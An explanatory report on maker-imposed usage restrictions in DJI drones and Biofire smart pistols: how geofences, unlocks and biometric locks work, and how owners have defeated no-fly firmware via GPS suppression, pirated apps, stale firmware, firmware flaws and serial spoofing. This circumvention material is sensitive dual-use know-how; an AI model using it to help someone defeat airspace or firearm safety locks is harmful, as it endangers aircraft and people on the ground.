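# Usage restrictions built into drones, guns and robots, and how they fail

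## What a built-in usage restriction is and whom it must stop

A usage restriction is a limit on what a device will do, which its maker builds in and which works against the device's own user. DJI, a Chinese maker of consumer drones, stores a map of airports in its aircraft. Under the rules in DJI's *Airport GEO Zones*, a drone beside a major runway will not take off, and a drone that flies up to the edge of the runway zone slows down and hovers there. (For US customers DJI turned these blocks into warnings in January 2025.)

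Biofire, a Colorado start-up, sells a pistol that stays locked until it recognises the fingerprint or face of an enrolled user. If a child finds it and pulls the trigger, it should not fire. Michigan Public's *The first smart gun with facial and fingerprint recognition* (2023) describes a demonstration at the company's firing range. The founder, Kai Kloepfer, fired the gun and put it down, then a reporter who was not enrolled picked it up and could not fire it. Biofire ran this test itself, with one adult who did not try to defeat the lock.

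Guns with built-in usage restrictions are called smart guns or personalized firearms. *A Review of Gun Safety Technologies* (Greene, 2013), a survey for the US Justice Department, defines a personalized firearm as one whose built-in components let only an authorised user or set of users fire it.

### The five parts

The restrictions on the drone and the pistol have the same five parts: a sensor, a stored rule, a decision, a physical means of blocking the action, and a channel for updates and unlocks. An unlock is permission from the maker or an authority that lifts the restriction for a given user, place or time. On a drone, most of this is in the firmware, the stored software that runs a device's hardware. Leswing (2015), in *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore*, describes the basic check, in which the drone compares its satellite position with a map of no-fly zones. A boundary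 on such a map is called a geofence. For the pistol, SHOT Business' *Biofire Debuts Smart Gun* (2023) lists the sensors and the firing system, and Biofire's answers to The Truth About Guns, a firearms website, cover how an owner adds and removes users.

| Part | DJI drone | Biofire pistol |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Satellite positioning receiver | Fingerprint reader, infrared face camera, infrared sensors in the grip |
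| Stored rule | Map of zones, with what each zone forbids | Prints and faces of up to five enrolled people |
| Decision | Is the aircraft in or near a zone? | Does the hand or face match an enrolled user? |
| Means of refusal | No take-off, a hover at the boundary, or an automatic landing | Electronic firing system that stays off |
| Channel for updates and unlocks | Flight app with an internet connection, and a verified account | A dock where the owner enrols users; no wireless link |

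Greene divides a gun's restriction more coarsely, into an authentication mechanism that recognises the user and a blocking mechanism that it triggers. The finer division is useful because each part is a different target for an opponent. A person can deceive the sensor, edit the stored rule, alter the deciding software, remove the blocking component, or obtain an unlock meant for somebody else. Any of these is circumvention if the device then does what its restriction forbids without a proper unlock.

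The sensors can't detect what a user intends. A drone's receiver gives the aircraft's position and a pistol's scanner identifies a hand, so makers have to use place and identity as rough substitutes for purpose. They are rough because drones and guns are dual-use, meaning they have both ordinary uses and harmful, often military, ones. Leswing points out that an airline might want to inspect its own planes with a drone, which would need to fly exactly where an attacker's would.

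Usage restrictions are harder to build into components than into complete products. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that a Russian drone that chose its own target and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer module that Nvidia sells commercially. The maker of a general-purpose computer has no obvious equivalent of position or a fingerprint to measure and base a rule on.

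### When the owner is the adversary

Ordinary device security protects an owner who cooperates with it. *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)*, which describes how Google's phone software protects its users, lists among its threats a locked phone in the complete physical control of an adversary. The owner of that phone chose the passcode, installs the updates and wants to keep the adversary out. A usage restriction often has to stop the owner, who can open the device, work on it for as long as they like, decline updates, or never connect it to a network again.

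Software engineers call this opponent the man at the end. *Man-at-the-End Software Protection as a Risk Analysis Process* (2020) notes that in most software security, attackers often do not own the software they exploit or the machines it runs on, whereas the man at the end has full access to the device and privileged control over it while working out the attack. *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (2023) lists the tools available, including simulators, debuggers that pause and trace a running program, and decompilers that turn a program back into readable code. *T-Edge* (2024), a design for running software securely on other people's hardware, treats the hardware's owner as the primary threat because the owner has physical control of it.

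Engineers who defend against such people aim only to delay them. In *Automatic Selection of Protections to Mitigate Risks Against Software Applications* (2025), the goal is to delay the attacker for a period the defender chooses, without slowing the software too much. A delay may be enough for a product that earns its money quickly, but it is less useful for a pistol, which can stay in use for decades.

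*Extended Report on the Obfuscated Integration of Software Protections* (2019) adds that these defences are mostly meant to stop attackers motivated by profit, and work best when those attackers expect so little return on their effort that they give up or never start. Someone who enjoys the puzzle, or wants the machine for a war, weighs the effort against a different reward.

The attacker's work also carries over from one device to the next. A bypass that works on every device of the same design is called a class break. After one person has spent months finding it, others can repeat it by following instructions. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) notes that isolating a program in a protected area of a chip does nothing for the rest of the fleet once one device is compromised. *Code Renewability for Native Software Protection* (2020) says that hardware flaws are typically very hard or impossible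 to fix, and that every system relying on the flawed hardware stays vulnerable. Software can be replaced if the update can reach the device and the owner allows it. Biofire left out any wireless link, which prevents remote attacks but also prevents the company from repairing a flawed gun remotely.

### Four kinds of person

How hard a restriction is to defeat depends on who is trying. The four cases that matter here are the careless user, the unauthorised user, the determined owner, and the hostile group or state.

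Careless users fly near an airport because they never looked at a chart. They don't try to defeat the restriction, so it stops them if its map is right and its sensor works. DJI built its system for such users. It says the designers generally had "newcomer and recreational users in mind" and that the main purpose was to inform people and prevent unintended flights.

An unauthorised user is someone who holds the device without permission. Greene lists the examples the US government had in mind when it funded research on guns: a child at home, a thief, and a suspect who seizes an officer's pistol. Popular Science's *How Guns Got Smarter* reports that 11 US police officers a year were being killed with their own weapons during struggles when Congress first funded a study in 1994. More people die in unintentional shootings by children. Nick Suplina of the gun control group Everytown told Michigan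 Public that there were more than 320 such shootings in 2022, with 145 deaths.

The people a gun lock must stop have very different amounts of time to defeat it. A suspect in a struggle has seconds, and a child has perhaps an afternoon but no tools or plan. A thief who gets the gun home has as much time as any owner, so a lock that reliably stops a child may only slow a thief down.

A determined owner wants the machine to do what the restriction forbids and will look for a way around it. In October 2026, DJI warned of a pirated copy of its flight app that lets drones take off in restricted zones (Seyfferth, 2026, *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt*). Owners who have this app don't need to know how to defeat the restriction themselves.

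Sources disagree about whether the same thing will happen to guns. According to SHOT Business, a firearms trade magazine, Biofire's encrypted electronics make it "impossible" to modify the pistol to bypass its biometrics. *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026), by the Maryland Handgun Roster Board, a state panel that reviews handguns, records members' concern that electronic firing systems can be hacked and that owners can easily bypass mechanical locks by removing or modifying components. The board knew of no public study or evaluation of personalized handguns since 2013, so no published independent test supports either the maker's claim or the members' concerns.

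A geofence restricts anyone who flies the drone, including its owner, whereas a personalized gun does not limit what its authorised owner shoots at. Kloepfer accepts that such a gun would not have prevented the 2012 mass shooting in Aurora, Colorado, that prompted the project. Designers need to treat the gun's owner as an opponent mainly because the owner may remove the lock, for convenience or out of distrust, and leave an ordinary pistol where a child can reach it.

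A hostile group or state has money, engineers and spare devices to destroy. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* ranks attackers by access, from someone who can only feed a device inputs and watch what it does, to someone who holds it and reads its storage, to a laboratory that strips the casing off chips and probes the circuits inside. On that scale, a child trying a fingerprint reader ranks lowest and a state ranks highest. *Smart Gun Technology*, from the US defence information centre HDIAC, nevertheless suggests that personalized weapons could become useless to an enemy who steals them. The lock would then have to withstand engineers with a workshop and many identical guns to practise on.

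All four kinds of user can encounter the same airport geofence. It stops the careless user at the runway. It treats a thief the same as the owner, because it checks only the drone's location. The determined owner can load the pirated app and take off. The hostile group can do the same, or build an aircraft that never had a geofence. Any figure for how often a restriction works therefore depends on the mix of people who encountered it.

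### Blocks, warnings and failures

A restriction can be a hard block, which stops an action, or a warning, which advises against it but can be dismissed, such as the DJI pop-up that asks the pilot to press "Confirm". A warning may work nearly as well as a block for careless users who would rather obey the rules, but it won't stop someone who has already decided to fly.

Hard blocks also stop authorised users. DJI says that almost every place that seemed suitable for a permanent geofence turned out to have authorised operators who needed to fly there. Hard blocks therefore usually come with unlocks, which create problems of their own. Pilots in the United States could get instant approval to fly near an airport from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, but then had to apply to DJI as well and wait for an employee to review the request. DJI says the delays affected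 public safety agencies most. It was defending its decision to drop the blocks when it said this, but pilots did need both approvals. For less sensitive zones, DJI let users unlock the drone themselves through an account tied to a phone number or credit card. This stops hardly anyone, but it leaves a record that investigators can use.

Makers also have to decide what happens when the restriction itself breaks down. If its sensor, battery or software fails, a device can either fail locked, meaning it stops working, or fail open, meaning it works as if it had no restriction. The choice depends on which mistake is worse; for a police officer, a pistol that will not fire is worse. The National Institute of Justice's *Baseline Specifications for Law Enforcement Service Pistols with Security Technology* (2016), which a group of US federal agencies drew up, calls for a lock that disables the pistol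 except in authorised hands. If the lock malfunctions, the pistol must default to a state in which it can fire. If someone tries to jam the lock's electronics, the pistol must detect the attempt and let the operator shoot. These requirements protect the officer, but they also mean that anyone who holds the gun could fire it by causing the right fault.

Biofire's pistol, by contrast, stays locked by default. It is for home defence, where the main fear is that a child will get hold of the gun. Gun Digest's *The Biofire Smart Gun* states that the pistol will not fire unless a fingerprint or face unlocks it, which implies that it will not fire with a dead battery. Biofire says the battery lasts for months, but Maryland board members objected that batteries are prone to failure and that added electronics could stop a gun from firing when somebody's life depends on it.

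DJI's drones fail open when they have no satellite signal. A drone can then fly into a restricted zone, and it lands automatically only once the signal returns. It is harder to make a drone fail locked than a pistol, because a drone that shuts off in flight falls.

### Timeline, 1994 to 2026

- 1994: Congress funded Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, to study whether smart guns could protect police from their own weapons.
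- 1998: The gun maker Colt showed police and prison officials a pistol that used a radio signal to verify its user, with $500,000 of federal money behind it, according to the Office of Justice Programs. In the same year, by Greene's account, the Florida company iGun developed a shotgun that a ring unlocks.
- 2002: New Jersey passed a law to make all handguns in the state smart guns within a few years of the first one going on sale anywhere in the country, as BU News Service's *‘Smart Gun’ Tech isn’t New, Nor are the Flaws and Political Obstacles* recounts.
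- 2013: DJI introduced its first no-fly zones. Greene found no personalized firearm on commercial sale in the United States.
- 2014: The German company Armatix sought American buyers for a pistol that a radio watch unlocks.
- 2015: DJI added temporary zones, for events such as forest fires, and let verified users unlock some areas themselves.
- 2016: The National Institute of Justice published its specifications for police pistols.
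- 2023: Biofire began taking orders.
- 2024: DJI began replacing hard blocks with warnings in Britain and parts of the European Union. In December Maryland's board approved the Biofire pistol for sale.
- 2025: DJI extended the change to the United States in January, as DJI (2025) announced.
- 2026: By June three personalized handguns were on sale in the United States, the Maryland board found. By early July the FAA had proposed new legal no-fly areas over critical sites, generally up to 400 feet above the ground, according to sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026). DJI's warning about the pirated app followed in October.

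## How drone firmware keeps an aircraft out of a no-fly zone

DJI named its no-fly system GEO, short for Geospatial Environment Online. GEO succeeded the company's first no-fly zones in late 2015, and DJI followed it with GEO 2.0 in 2018. In the United States the system could stop a flight outright until January 2025. (An American pilot now ticks a box to accept responsibility, as DroneXL's *DJI Geo Zones Drone Flight Restrictions* (2025) explains.)

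### One flight near a runway

Suppose that in 2019 a pilot puts a Matrice 200, one of DJI's commercial drones, on the grass beside a runway at a large airport and switches it on. The drone calculates its position from the signals of GPS satellites and their Russian counterpart, GLONASS. The firmware compares that position with its stored map, which puts the drone inside a Restricted Zone. According to DJI's *Matrice 200 User Manual* (2018), the motors will not start.

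The pilot drives several kilometres away, takes off and flies back towards the airport, but the drone stops at the edge of the Restricted Zone. The pilot can turn it round, but pushing the sticks forward has no effect, according to DJI's *Unlock Flyzone Sample* (2024), a guide for app developers. Programming the route in advance doesn't help either. On the Mavic Pro, a smaller model, DJI did not let pilots set waypoints inside a no-fly zone.

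In some areas further out, the drone may fly only below a set height. If it arrives above that height, it stops outside the area, and if it arrives lower, it can enter but cannot climb past the limit.

When a drone regains its satellite signal inside a Restricted Zone, the app starts a 20-second countdown, after which the drone makes a forced landing. During the descent the pilot can steer sideways but cannot use the throttle or the button that sends the drone home. DJI recommends flying to a safe place to land. In its normal flight mode a Matrice 200 can cover about 340 metres in 20 seconds, which is often enough to get clear of a road or a crowd.

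The comparison with the map needs only simple geometry. For a circular zone, the software calculates the drone's distance from the centre and checks whether it is less than the radius. Azeem, Tareen and Ullah (2026), in *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing*, use the haversine formula, which gives the distance between two points on a sphere:

a = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²(Δλ/2)

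distance = 2R · atan2(√a, √(1 − a))

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes of the two points, Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude, and R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km.

A zone with straight sides needs a different test. In *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd (2021) describe the usual one, which draws a line outwards from the drone and counts how many of the zone's edges the line crosses. If the number is odd, the drone is inside. For example, a line that starts inside a rectangle crosses one edge, while a line that starts outside crosses none or two.

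### What runs on the aircraft and what runs on the phone

DJI stores its map of no-fly zones on the aircraft or on the pilot's phone, depending on the model. According to its developer documentation, the Phantom 4, Mavic, Spark, Inspire 2 and Matrice 200 series have a "precise" database in the aircraft's firmware. Older drones such as the Phantom 3 and Inspire 1 use a "basic" database on the pilot's phone. A drone that carries the database on board can check its position against the map even when the phone has no connection.

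The app handles most of what involves the pilot or DJI's servers. It displays the zones and warnings, runs the countdown, logs the pilot in and fetches unlocks. It also checks the map version against the latest one online and can download a new map if the phone's is out of date. It does so automatically when DJI considers the update compulsory for safety. To update the aircraft's map, the pilot has to install new firmware through the app or a computer.

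In China, DJI also used the app to enforce registration. According to a DJI tutorial for developers, if the app is not activated, or the drone is not linked to the user's account where this is required, the drone will stay within a circle 100 metres across and below 30 metres, and the live camera picture will stop working.

### The zone types and what the pilot must do

DJI sorted places into four main types of zone, according to how much it wanted to discourage flying there.

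| Zone | Examples | What the drone does | What the pilot must do to fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Heliports, private airstrips | Flies normally | Read the message |
| Enhanced warning | Outer ring around an airport, wildlife areas | Flies normally once the pilot confirms | Confirm in the app |
| Authorization | Wider area around a runway | Motors will not start | Log in to a verified account and unlock the zone |
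| Restricted | Runway and the ends of its flight paths | Motors will not start; stops at the boundary | Send DJI written permission from an authority and load an unlock |

The Matrice manual lists Altitude Zones, where height is limited, as a fifth type. DJI's documents also differ on enhanced warning zones. According to its airport page, the user only has to press "Confirm", but according to the developer documentation, the user must log in.

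Only authorization and restricted zones prevent a drone from flying, so a place's category matters more than whether it appears on the map. DJI based some of its categories on the wording of American law. One part of a 2012 aviation statute required hobbyists to contact "an airport" before flying nearby. Another part, about drones flown by public bodies, listed heliports and seaplane bases separately from airports. DJI concluded that "airport" was the narrower term and left heliports, seaplane bases and private airstrips out of its authorization zones, so even a busy heliport could get only a warning.

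DJI also weighed the drawbacks of blocking flights around Washington. It made the circle within a 15-mile radius of the city a restricted zone and the ring from 15 to 30 miles out an authorization zone, even though federal rules require pilots of crewed aircraft to have special training in that ring. The ring covers about 2,120 square miles, and DJI pointed out that it contains long-standing model aircraft clubs and many indoor places where a drone would not cause concern.

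### How a pilot got an unlock

DJI offered two kinds of unlock. The first, self-unlocking, worked for authorization zones, and pilots could do it in the app at the time of the flight or on DJI's website beforehand. The pilot chose a zone and logged in to a verified account. The app then sent the account details and the drone's serial number to DJI. DJI described this as "flexible unlocking based on operator judgment" and did not make pilots prove they had permission to fly. Self-unlocking was available only in certain countries.

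For a restricted zone the pilot needed a custom unlock, which involved more checking. In a guide on its forum, DJI listed what an applicant had to supply:

- name, email address and phone number
- the serial number of the drone's flight controller
- the latitude and longitude of the area, with its radius and height
- a document from the local government authorising the flight

The document also limited the area and height that the pilot could request. An unlock lasted up to a year for a personal user and three years for an organisation that DJI had authenticated. DJI promised a reply within an hour. In 2018 it had promised professional pilots a code within 30 minutes, according to an announcement in Sensors and Systems, *DJI Refines Geofencing To Enhance Airport Safety, Clarify Restrictions* (2018).

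Approval alone did not change anything on the drone. According to DJI's developer guide, the pilot then logs in, and the app downloads the account's licences. The app sends the aircraft the licences that carry its serial number, and the pilot switches one on. Each licence is valid for a limited period and cannot unlock another drone, even one with the same owner. On some commercial models the pilot can instead unlock an authorization zone by entering its identification number, and the zone locks again when the drone restarts.

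Unlocking a zone could also trap the drone inside it. MK, an owner writing on the MavicPilots forum, was puzzled by a passage in a DJI manual which said that an aircraft could not leave an unlocked zone after entering it. A drone that had taken off outside the zone would therefore be unable to return home. In Vagal and colleagues' terms, a "keep-out" fence had become a "keep-in" fence. Pilots could avoid the problem by taking off inside the unlocked area, but a pilot at the edge of a disaster zone could easily fail to realise this.

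### Circles around airports

DJI's earlier airport zones were circles with a sloping ceiling around them. DJI's *Inspire 2 User Manual* (2017) describes an inner circle whose radius, R1, depends on the size and shape of the airport. Drones can't take off inside it. For the next mile outwards they can fly under a ceiling that starts at 20 metres and rises at 15 degrees. At a distance of d metres from the inner circle, the ceiling in metres is therefore:

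h = 20 + d · tan 15°

At a distance of 500 metres, this gives a height of about 154 metres, and at one kilometre about 288. The manual's text could also mean that the slope starts 20 metres away from the airport, but its diagram shows 20 metres as a height. Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019) also read it as a height in *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*.

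At the outer edge, one mile from the inner circle, the formula gives a ceiling of 451 metres, but the manual gives 500. A straight slope would need an angle of about 16.6 degrees to reach 500 metres there. The manual also sets 500 metres as the drone's maximum height everywhere, so the ceiling may jump to this general limit where the slope ends. DJI's *Phantom 4 Pro / Pro+ Series User Manual* (2018) gives the same figures.

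Circles suit airports badly because runways are long and narrow, and planes fly low mainly in line with them. The Matrice manual mentions 1.5 miles (2.4 km) as a commonly recommended radius. An inner circle of that size, centered on the midpoint of a 3 km runway, extends 2.4 km to either side, where planes rarely fly low, but only 0.9 km beyond each end, where landing planes always do.

The sloping ceiling does little to fix this. A plane on the standard 3-degree approach is about 105 metres up when it is 2 km from the runway. The drone ceiling at that point would be about 311 metres, so a drone could hover in the plane's path without breaking any of DJI's limits. The circle covers too little of the approaches at the runway's ends, and enlarging it to cover them would block far more land at the sides, where it already blocks too much.

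### Runway-shaped zones

GEO 2.0 replaced the circles with shapes that follow the runway. DJI took the dimensions of these shapes from international standards for keeping the airspace around runways clear of obstacles, and sorted airports into high, medium and low risk. It began introducing the system in the United States in November 2018, and DJI (2019) announced its launch across 32 European countries the following February. Older models such as the Phantom 3 and Inspire 1 stayed on the original system.

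On DJI's airport page, the restricted zone is a rectangle 1.2 km wide that extends 3 km beyond each end of the runway. Beyond each end of the rectangle, two areas with height limits fan out one after the other at an angle of 8.5 degrees, making the whole shape look like a bow tie. Drones must stay below 60 metres in the first area, which is 3.6 km long, and below 150 metres in the second, which is 8.4 km long and ends 15 km from the runway.

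For the 3 km runway, the rectangle covers 10.8 square kilometres, compared with about 18.3 for the old circle. Although smaller, the new zone includes the point 2 km out where the old rules allowed a drone to hover in front of a landing plane. Where the rectangle ends, a plane on a 3-degree approach is at about 157 metres, and drones are limited to 60 metres.

An oval authorization zone surrounds the runway to a distance of 4 km, and an enhanced warning zone extends 2 km beyond it. A pilot 1 km to the side of the runway still needed an unlock to take off, but could now get one by logging in, without a government document. The change made flying easier for people with a reason to be there, but it also made the restrictions in more of the area near the airport depend on pilots' honesty.

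### Failures without an attacker

Satellite positioning is accurate enough for zones of this size. DJI gives the Matrice's horizontal accuracy when hovering on GPS as 1.5 metres, compared with a rectangle 1.2 km wide. Delay can matter more. The small drone that Azeem and colleagues built took 1,033 milliseconds to respond, and 1,000 of those came from its positioning module, which updated once a second. The Matrice travels 17 metres in a second at its normal top speed. A fence needs a margin for this and for braking, but a few dozen metres are enough.

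Errors in the map can be much larger. Wallace and colleagues tracked DJI drones over Tampa, Florida, and found none in a restricted zone. They also compared the company's zones with the real sites. Three downtown heliports had warning zones with a radius of 160 metres, and the zones were not always centred on the helipad. With a zone that small, an error of 100 metres leaves one side of the pad almost unprotected. DJI warned that its boundaries might differ from the official ones.

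Maps also go out of date. A drone that has been stored for a year still has last year's zones, and the app cannot check for a newer map without an internet connection. According to the developer documentation, when the app does detect an old map on the aircraft, updating it is up to the user.

Temporary restrictions depend even more on a connection, because a permanent map can't include a forest fire that hasn't started yet. DJI sent these restrictions to pilots through the app. This probably works well at a stadium, but wildfires often burn where phone coverage is poor, and a pilot there may be unable to receive the restriction that protects firefighting aircraft.

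Indoors, a drone may have no satellite fix, and according to the Matrice manual, only height limits then apply. This is sensible for someone filming inside a warehouse, which may stand inside an airport's authorization zone. The same rule applies outdoors when tall buildings block the signal. According to the Inspire 2 manual, a drone without a fix can fly up to 8 metres high if its vision positioning is on and 30 metres if it is off, with no limit on distance.

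Those low ceilings offer some protection, because a plane on a 3-degree approach is below 30 metres only in about the last 570 metres before the runway. But the ceilings may not apply to every flight without a satellite fix. In polar regions, where satellite positioning does not work, the drone switches to A-mode, for which the manual gives a default height limit of 500 metres.

Height limits have a further weakness because DJI's drones measure altitude from where they took off. If the limits around airports use the same measurement, a drone that takes off from a hill 50 metres above the runway can fly 110 metres above the runway where the limit is 60 metres.

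### Fences that the owner sets

ArduPilot and PX4 are open-source flight programs that anyone can install on a drone they build or buy. They also support geofences, but the owner decides where the fence goes and what the drone does on reaching it. A farmer might use a geofence to keep a drone over one field, and a researcher might use one to bring a drone down before it drifts out of a test area.

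Vagal and colleagues show how much control a drone's owner can have over its no-fly zones. They built a drone for under $500 from a Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) and an autopilot board that supports ArduPilot. They exported map data from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, and wrote software to draw fences around the places they chose. In their simulator, the software steered the drone away from a restricted place, and if the user overrode it, the drone landed before entering.

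The researchers wanted fences that fit more closely, because fences that are too large block legal flights and fences that are too small let drones into restricted areas. They generated 1,309 fences in an English urban area and found that their method enclosed sites more tightly than automatically drawn polygons did. Drawing the fences took one to two seconds longer, but checking the drone's position took roughly the same time with either method, a little under 0.3 seconds on the real drone. OpenStreetMap had no altitude data, so it could not supply height limits like those DJI sets around runways.

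A fence of this kind protects an owner who wants it, but it is not a usage restriction, because the person it limits can move it, shrink it or switch it off. Azeem and colleagues note that conventional geofencing depends on "cooperative flight firmware". The owner of an open-source drone chooses the firmware, so someone who wants to fly one over a runway has no manufacturer's block to get around.

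## How owners have got round no-fly firmware

By June 2017, a small Russian business was selling modifications to get DJI drones past their no-fly zones, for around $350, either as software or as an extra circuit. DroneLife (2017) reported that a modified drone could enter the zones and climb above 500 metres. In VICE's *Drone Pilots Are Buying Russian Software*, a spokesperson for the business praised DJI's efforts on safety but argued that limits should follow local laws. Other people simply enjoyed taking on the industry leader, according to Murison (2017) in *DJI Issues Firmware Update to Prevent Hackers Evading Geo*. That July, DroneLife (2017) noted reports of pilots holding contests for photos taken at high altitude.

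The bypass soon became cheaper. By July the modifications cost about $200 on average, and hackers had reverse-engineered the paid software and released it for free, according to SiliconANGLE's *DJI updates drone software to prevent flight restriction hacking* (2017). Instructions for modifying the firmware also spread through YouTube, Facebook, drone forums and Slack groups, according to a Motherboard article quoted in Super Punch's *DJI Is Locking Down Its Drones Against a Growing Army* (2017).

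DJI removed the vulnerable firmware from its servers and automatically updated drones that were running it. It said the new firmware fixed the reported issues on the Mavic Pro, Spark, Inspire 2 and several Phantom models. Kevin Finisterre, one of several security researchers who had been warning DJI since at least April, disagreed. The security company Sophos quotes him as saying the bugs he had disclosed had "NOT been fixed" and that he could still hack the drones.

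An owner can attack several parts of a no-fly system. DJI's designers based each part on an assumption that was not true of every owner.

### The position signal

DJI's designers assumed that a drone would lose its satellite signal only by accident, so the no-fly zones stop applying when the drone can't determine its position. An owner who can cause this on purpose can get round the zones.

RedFly, the pirated flight app circulating in October 2026, seems to exploit this. According to 网易's *盗版大疆APP宣称可关闭GPS、解除120米限高，大疆回应* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report carried by the portal NetEase, RedFly's developer modified an older version of DJI's own app, DJI Fly. RedFly works with several of DJI's current remote controllers. Official app stores do not carry it, but people were selling it on second-hand and social media platforms for 3 to 10 yuan (less than two US dollars), and it was also available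 free.

Sellers said that RedFly removed the no-fly warnings, switched off the controller's GPS and raised the height limit in some areas from 120 to 500 metres. They said it also switched off Remote ID, which broadcasts the drone's identity and position, and the location of its operator or take-off point. Without Remote ID, police near an airport would find it harder to trace the pilot.

A reporter tested the main claim in a no-fly zone in Fuzhou, in south-eastern China. An unmodified drone could not take off there. With RedFly suppressing the GPS position, the drone took off, and its camera and controls worked normally. The reporter described only this one trial and no test of the height limit or Remote ID, so the only evidence for those claims is the sellers' word. The reporter also did not explain the mechanism, but the result is as expected if the drone flies freely when it has no position.

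DJI could close this gap by grounding every drone that lacks a satellite fix, but that would also prevent legitimate indoor flights, such as a photographer's in a warehouse.

An owner might also supply a false position. In *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues (2023) examined DJI's tracking broadcast, DroneID, which gives the location of the drone and its pilot. When they faked the pilot's location on the phone, the drone broadcast the false location, however far away it was. They concluded that nothing checked whether the coordinates were consistent. Faking the phone's location would not have got a drone into a no-fly zone, because the zone check uses the drone's own receiver. But police who followed the broadcast would have looked for the pilot in the wrong place.

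### The zone map

In 2017, DJI's updates removed the bypasses, and some owners stopped installing them. DJI had assumed that owners would keep their software up to date, which most people have reason to do because updates usually fix faults and add features. In a PhantomPilots forum thread about the Motherboard article *DJI Is Locking Down Its Drones Against a Growing Army*, one owner planned to stay with "very old firmware and app versions" and block automatic updates. This owner intended to fly legally, but feared that pilots who broke the rules would lead to more mandatory restrictions.

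Refusing updates is a weak bypass by itself, because the old map still contains every airport it had when the owner stopped updating. The greater risk is that the old firmware still has flaws that the newer version fixed, and the owner can exploit them at any time.

DJI therefore had a reason to install updates without waiting for the owner, but in 2020 the security firm Synacktiv criticised its Go 4 app for updating itself in a way that allegedly broke the rules of Google's app store. DJI replied that automatic updates helped to protect the no-fly zones. According to Schiller and colleagues, the app disappeared from the store in 2021 without an official explanation. Android users then had to download it from DJI's website and override a default security setting to install it. Pilots who are used to doing this for the genuine app may be less suspicious of a pirated one.

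Owners can also change the data stored on the drone. 新华网's *网警侦破非法破解无人机案件，依法严惩“黑飞”幕后推手* (2026), a Chinese police statement that the Xinhua news agency republished, describes a man in Shenzhen, surnamed Hu, who altered drones' system data to remove their location and height limits, then sold them online at a mark-up, making more than 20,000 yuan. Police found records on the drones of several flights above the legal height, and in June 2026 a court sentenced him to eight months in prison. It is unclear from the statement whether he edited the map or disabled the check that uses it.

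### The decision software

DJI encrypts and signs its firmware so that its drones can reject software from anyone else. The designers assumed this would keep owners from changing the code that controls whether a drone may fly. By 2023, members of the DJI hacking community had leaked some of the encryption keys, and Schiller and colleagues confirmed that the keys were genuine.

Schiller's team, from Ruhr University Bochum and the CISPA research centre in Saarbrücken, then looked for flaws in the software itself. They tested three drones, the Mini 2, Mavic Air 2 and Mavic 2 Pro, and a remote controller, and later reproduced their findings on the newer Mavic 3. Their main method was fuzzing, in which a program sends a device huge numbers of partly random inputs and watches for errors. They generated about 7.8 million commands in the format the drone's components use to communicate. A full run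 took about nine hours, at around 400 commands a second with pauses to restart crashed drones.

Many flaws do not cause a crash, so the researchers also had their program read the screen of DJI's app on a connected phone. If the app displayed a different serial number, for example, the program searched back through the commands for the one that caused the change. The program found two of the flaws only this way. One let an attacker run commands on the drone, and the other let an attacker change its serial number.

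The team found 16 vulnerabilities in all:

| Kind of flaw | Number | What an attacker could do | DJI's severity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 7 | Crash the drone's software | 4 medium, 3 low |
| Buffer overflow | 5 | Crash the flight controller, and possibly more | Medium |
| Arbitrary code execution | 2 | Run their own commands on the drone | Medium |
| Identity spoofing | 1 | Change the drone's serial number | Medium |
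| Signature bypass | 1 | Alter the firmware of the radio chip | Critical |

An attacker who had taken over the pilot's phone could trigger 14 of these flaws during a flight. The seven denial-of-service flaws and the five buffer overflows are of little use to an owner who wants to fly over an airport. They mainly endanger the pilot and people on the ground, because a drone falls if its flight controller crashes.

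The signature bypass is more relevant to usage restrictions. The researchers found it by reading the code, without fuzzing. The radio chip verified that its firmware came from DJI, then applied small patch files that DJI had neither signed nor encrypted. Someone with physical access to the drone or its controller could therefore change the code after the check. On the Mini 2, the researchers also found a debugging mode that was supposed to require the right response but seemed to accept any response.

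The paper treats this kind of access as a precondition for disabling restrictions and does not report a flight into a no-fly zone. Ruhr University Bochum's press release, *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI* (2023), states more firmly that an attacker could override the no-fly mechanisms. It also says that all four drone models had flaws, whereas the paper lists none for the Mavic 2 Pro. That model may simply have had an easier test, because it used an older app that the screen-reading program could not handle.

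### The unlock channel

DJI ties each unlock licence to the serial number of one drone's flight controller. This assumes the number cannot change. DJI's security white paper stated that it must be unique and immutable, but Schiller and colleagues' program changed it on a Mini 2.

If a licence depends only on the serial number, an owner could in principle copy a police drone's number and use its unlock. The researchers showed only that a drone could broadcast a false identity. DJI may have had other checks that would have caught the copied number.

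Most owners also don't need to go to the trouble of forging an unlock. A pilot whose software no longer checks the map doesn't need one. In an authorization zone, a pilot could use self-unlocking, which DJI trusted pilots to do honestly. Doing it dishonestly didn't circumvent the restriction, because DJI had granted the unlock, but the drone ended up in the same airspace as it would have with a forged one.

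### The whole flight controller

On a DJI drone, the flight controller reads the sensors, sends instructions to the motors, checks the map of no-fly zones and approves each take-off. An owner who replaces it with one from another maker removes the whole restriction. DJI cannot restore the restriction with an update, because the software that would receive the update is gone.

The designers could reasonably assume that few customers would replace the controller. People buy a DJI drone largely because it flies steadily and sends back good video, and a new controller has to work with the motors, the camera and the radio before the drone is worth flying again. That assumption is right about most hobbyists, but not about people with engineering skills and a strong reason to do the work, such as those who modify drones for use on the front line.

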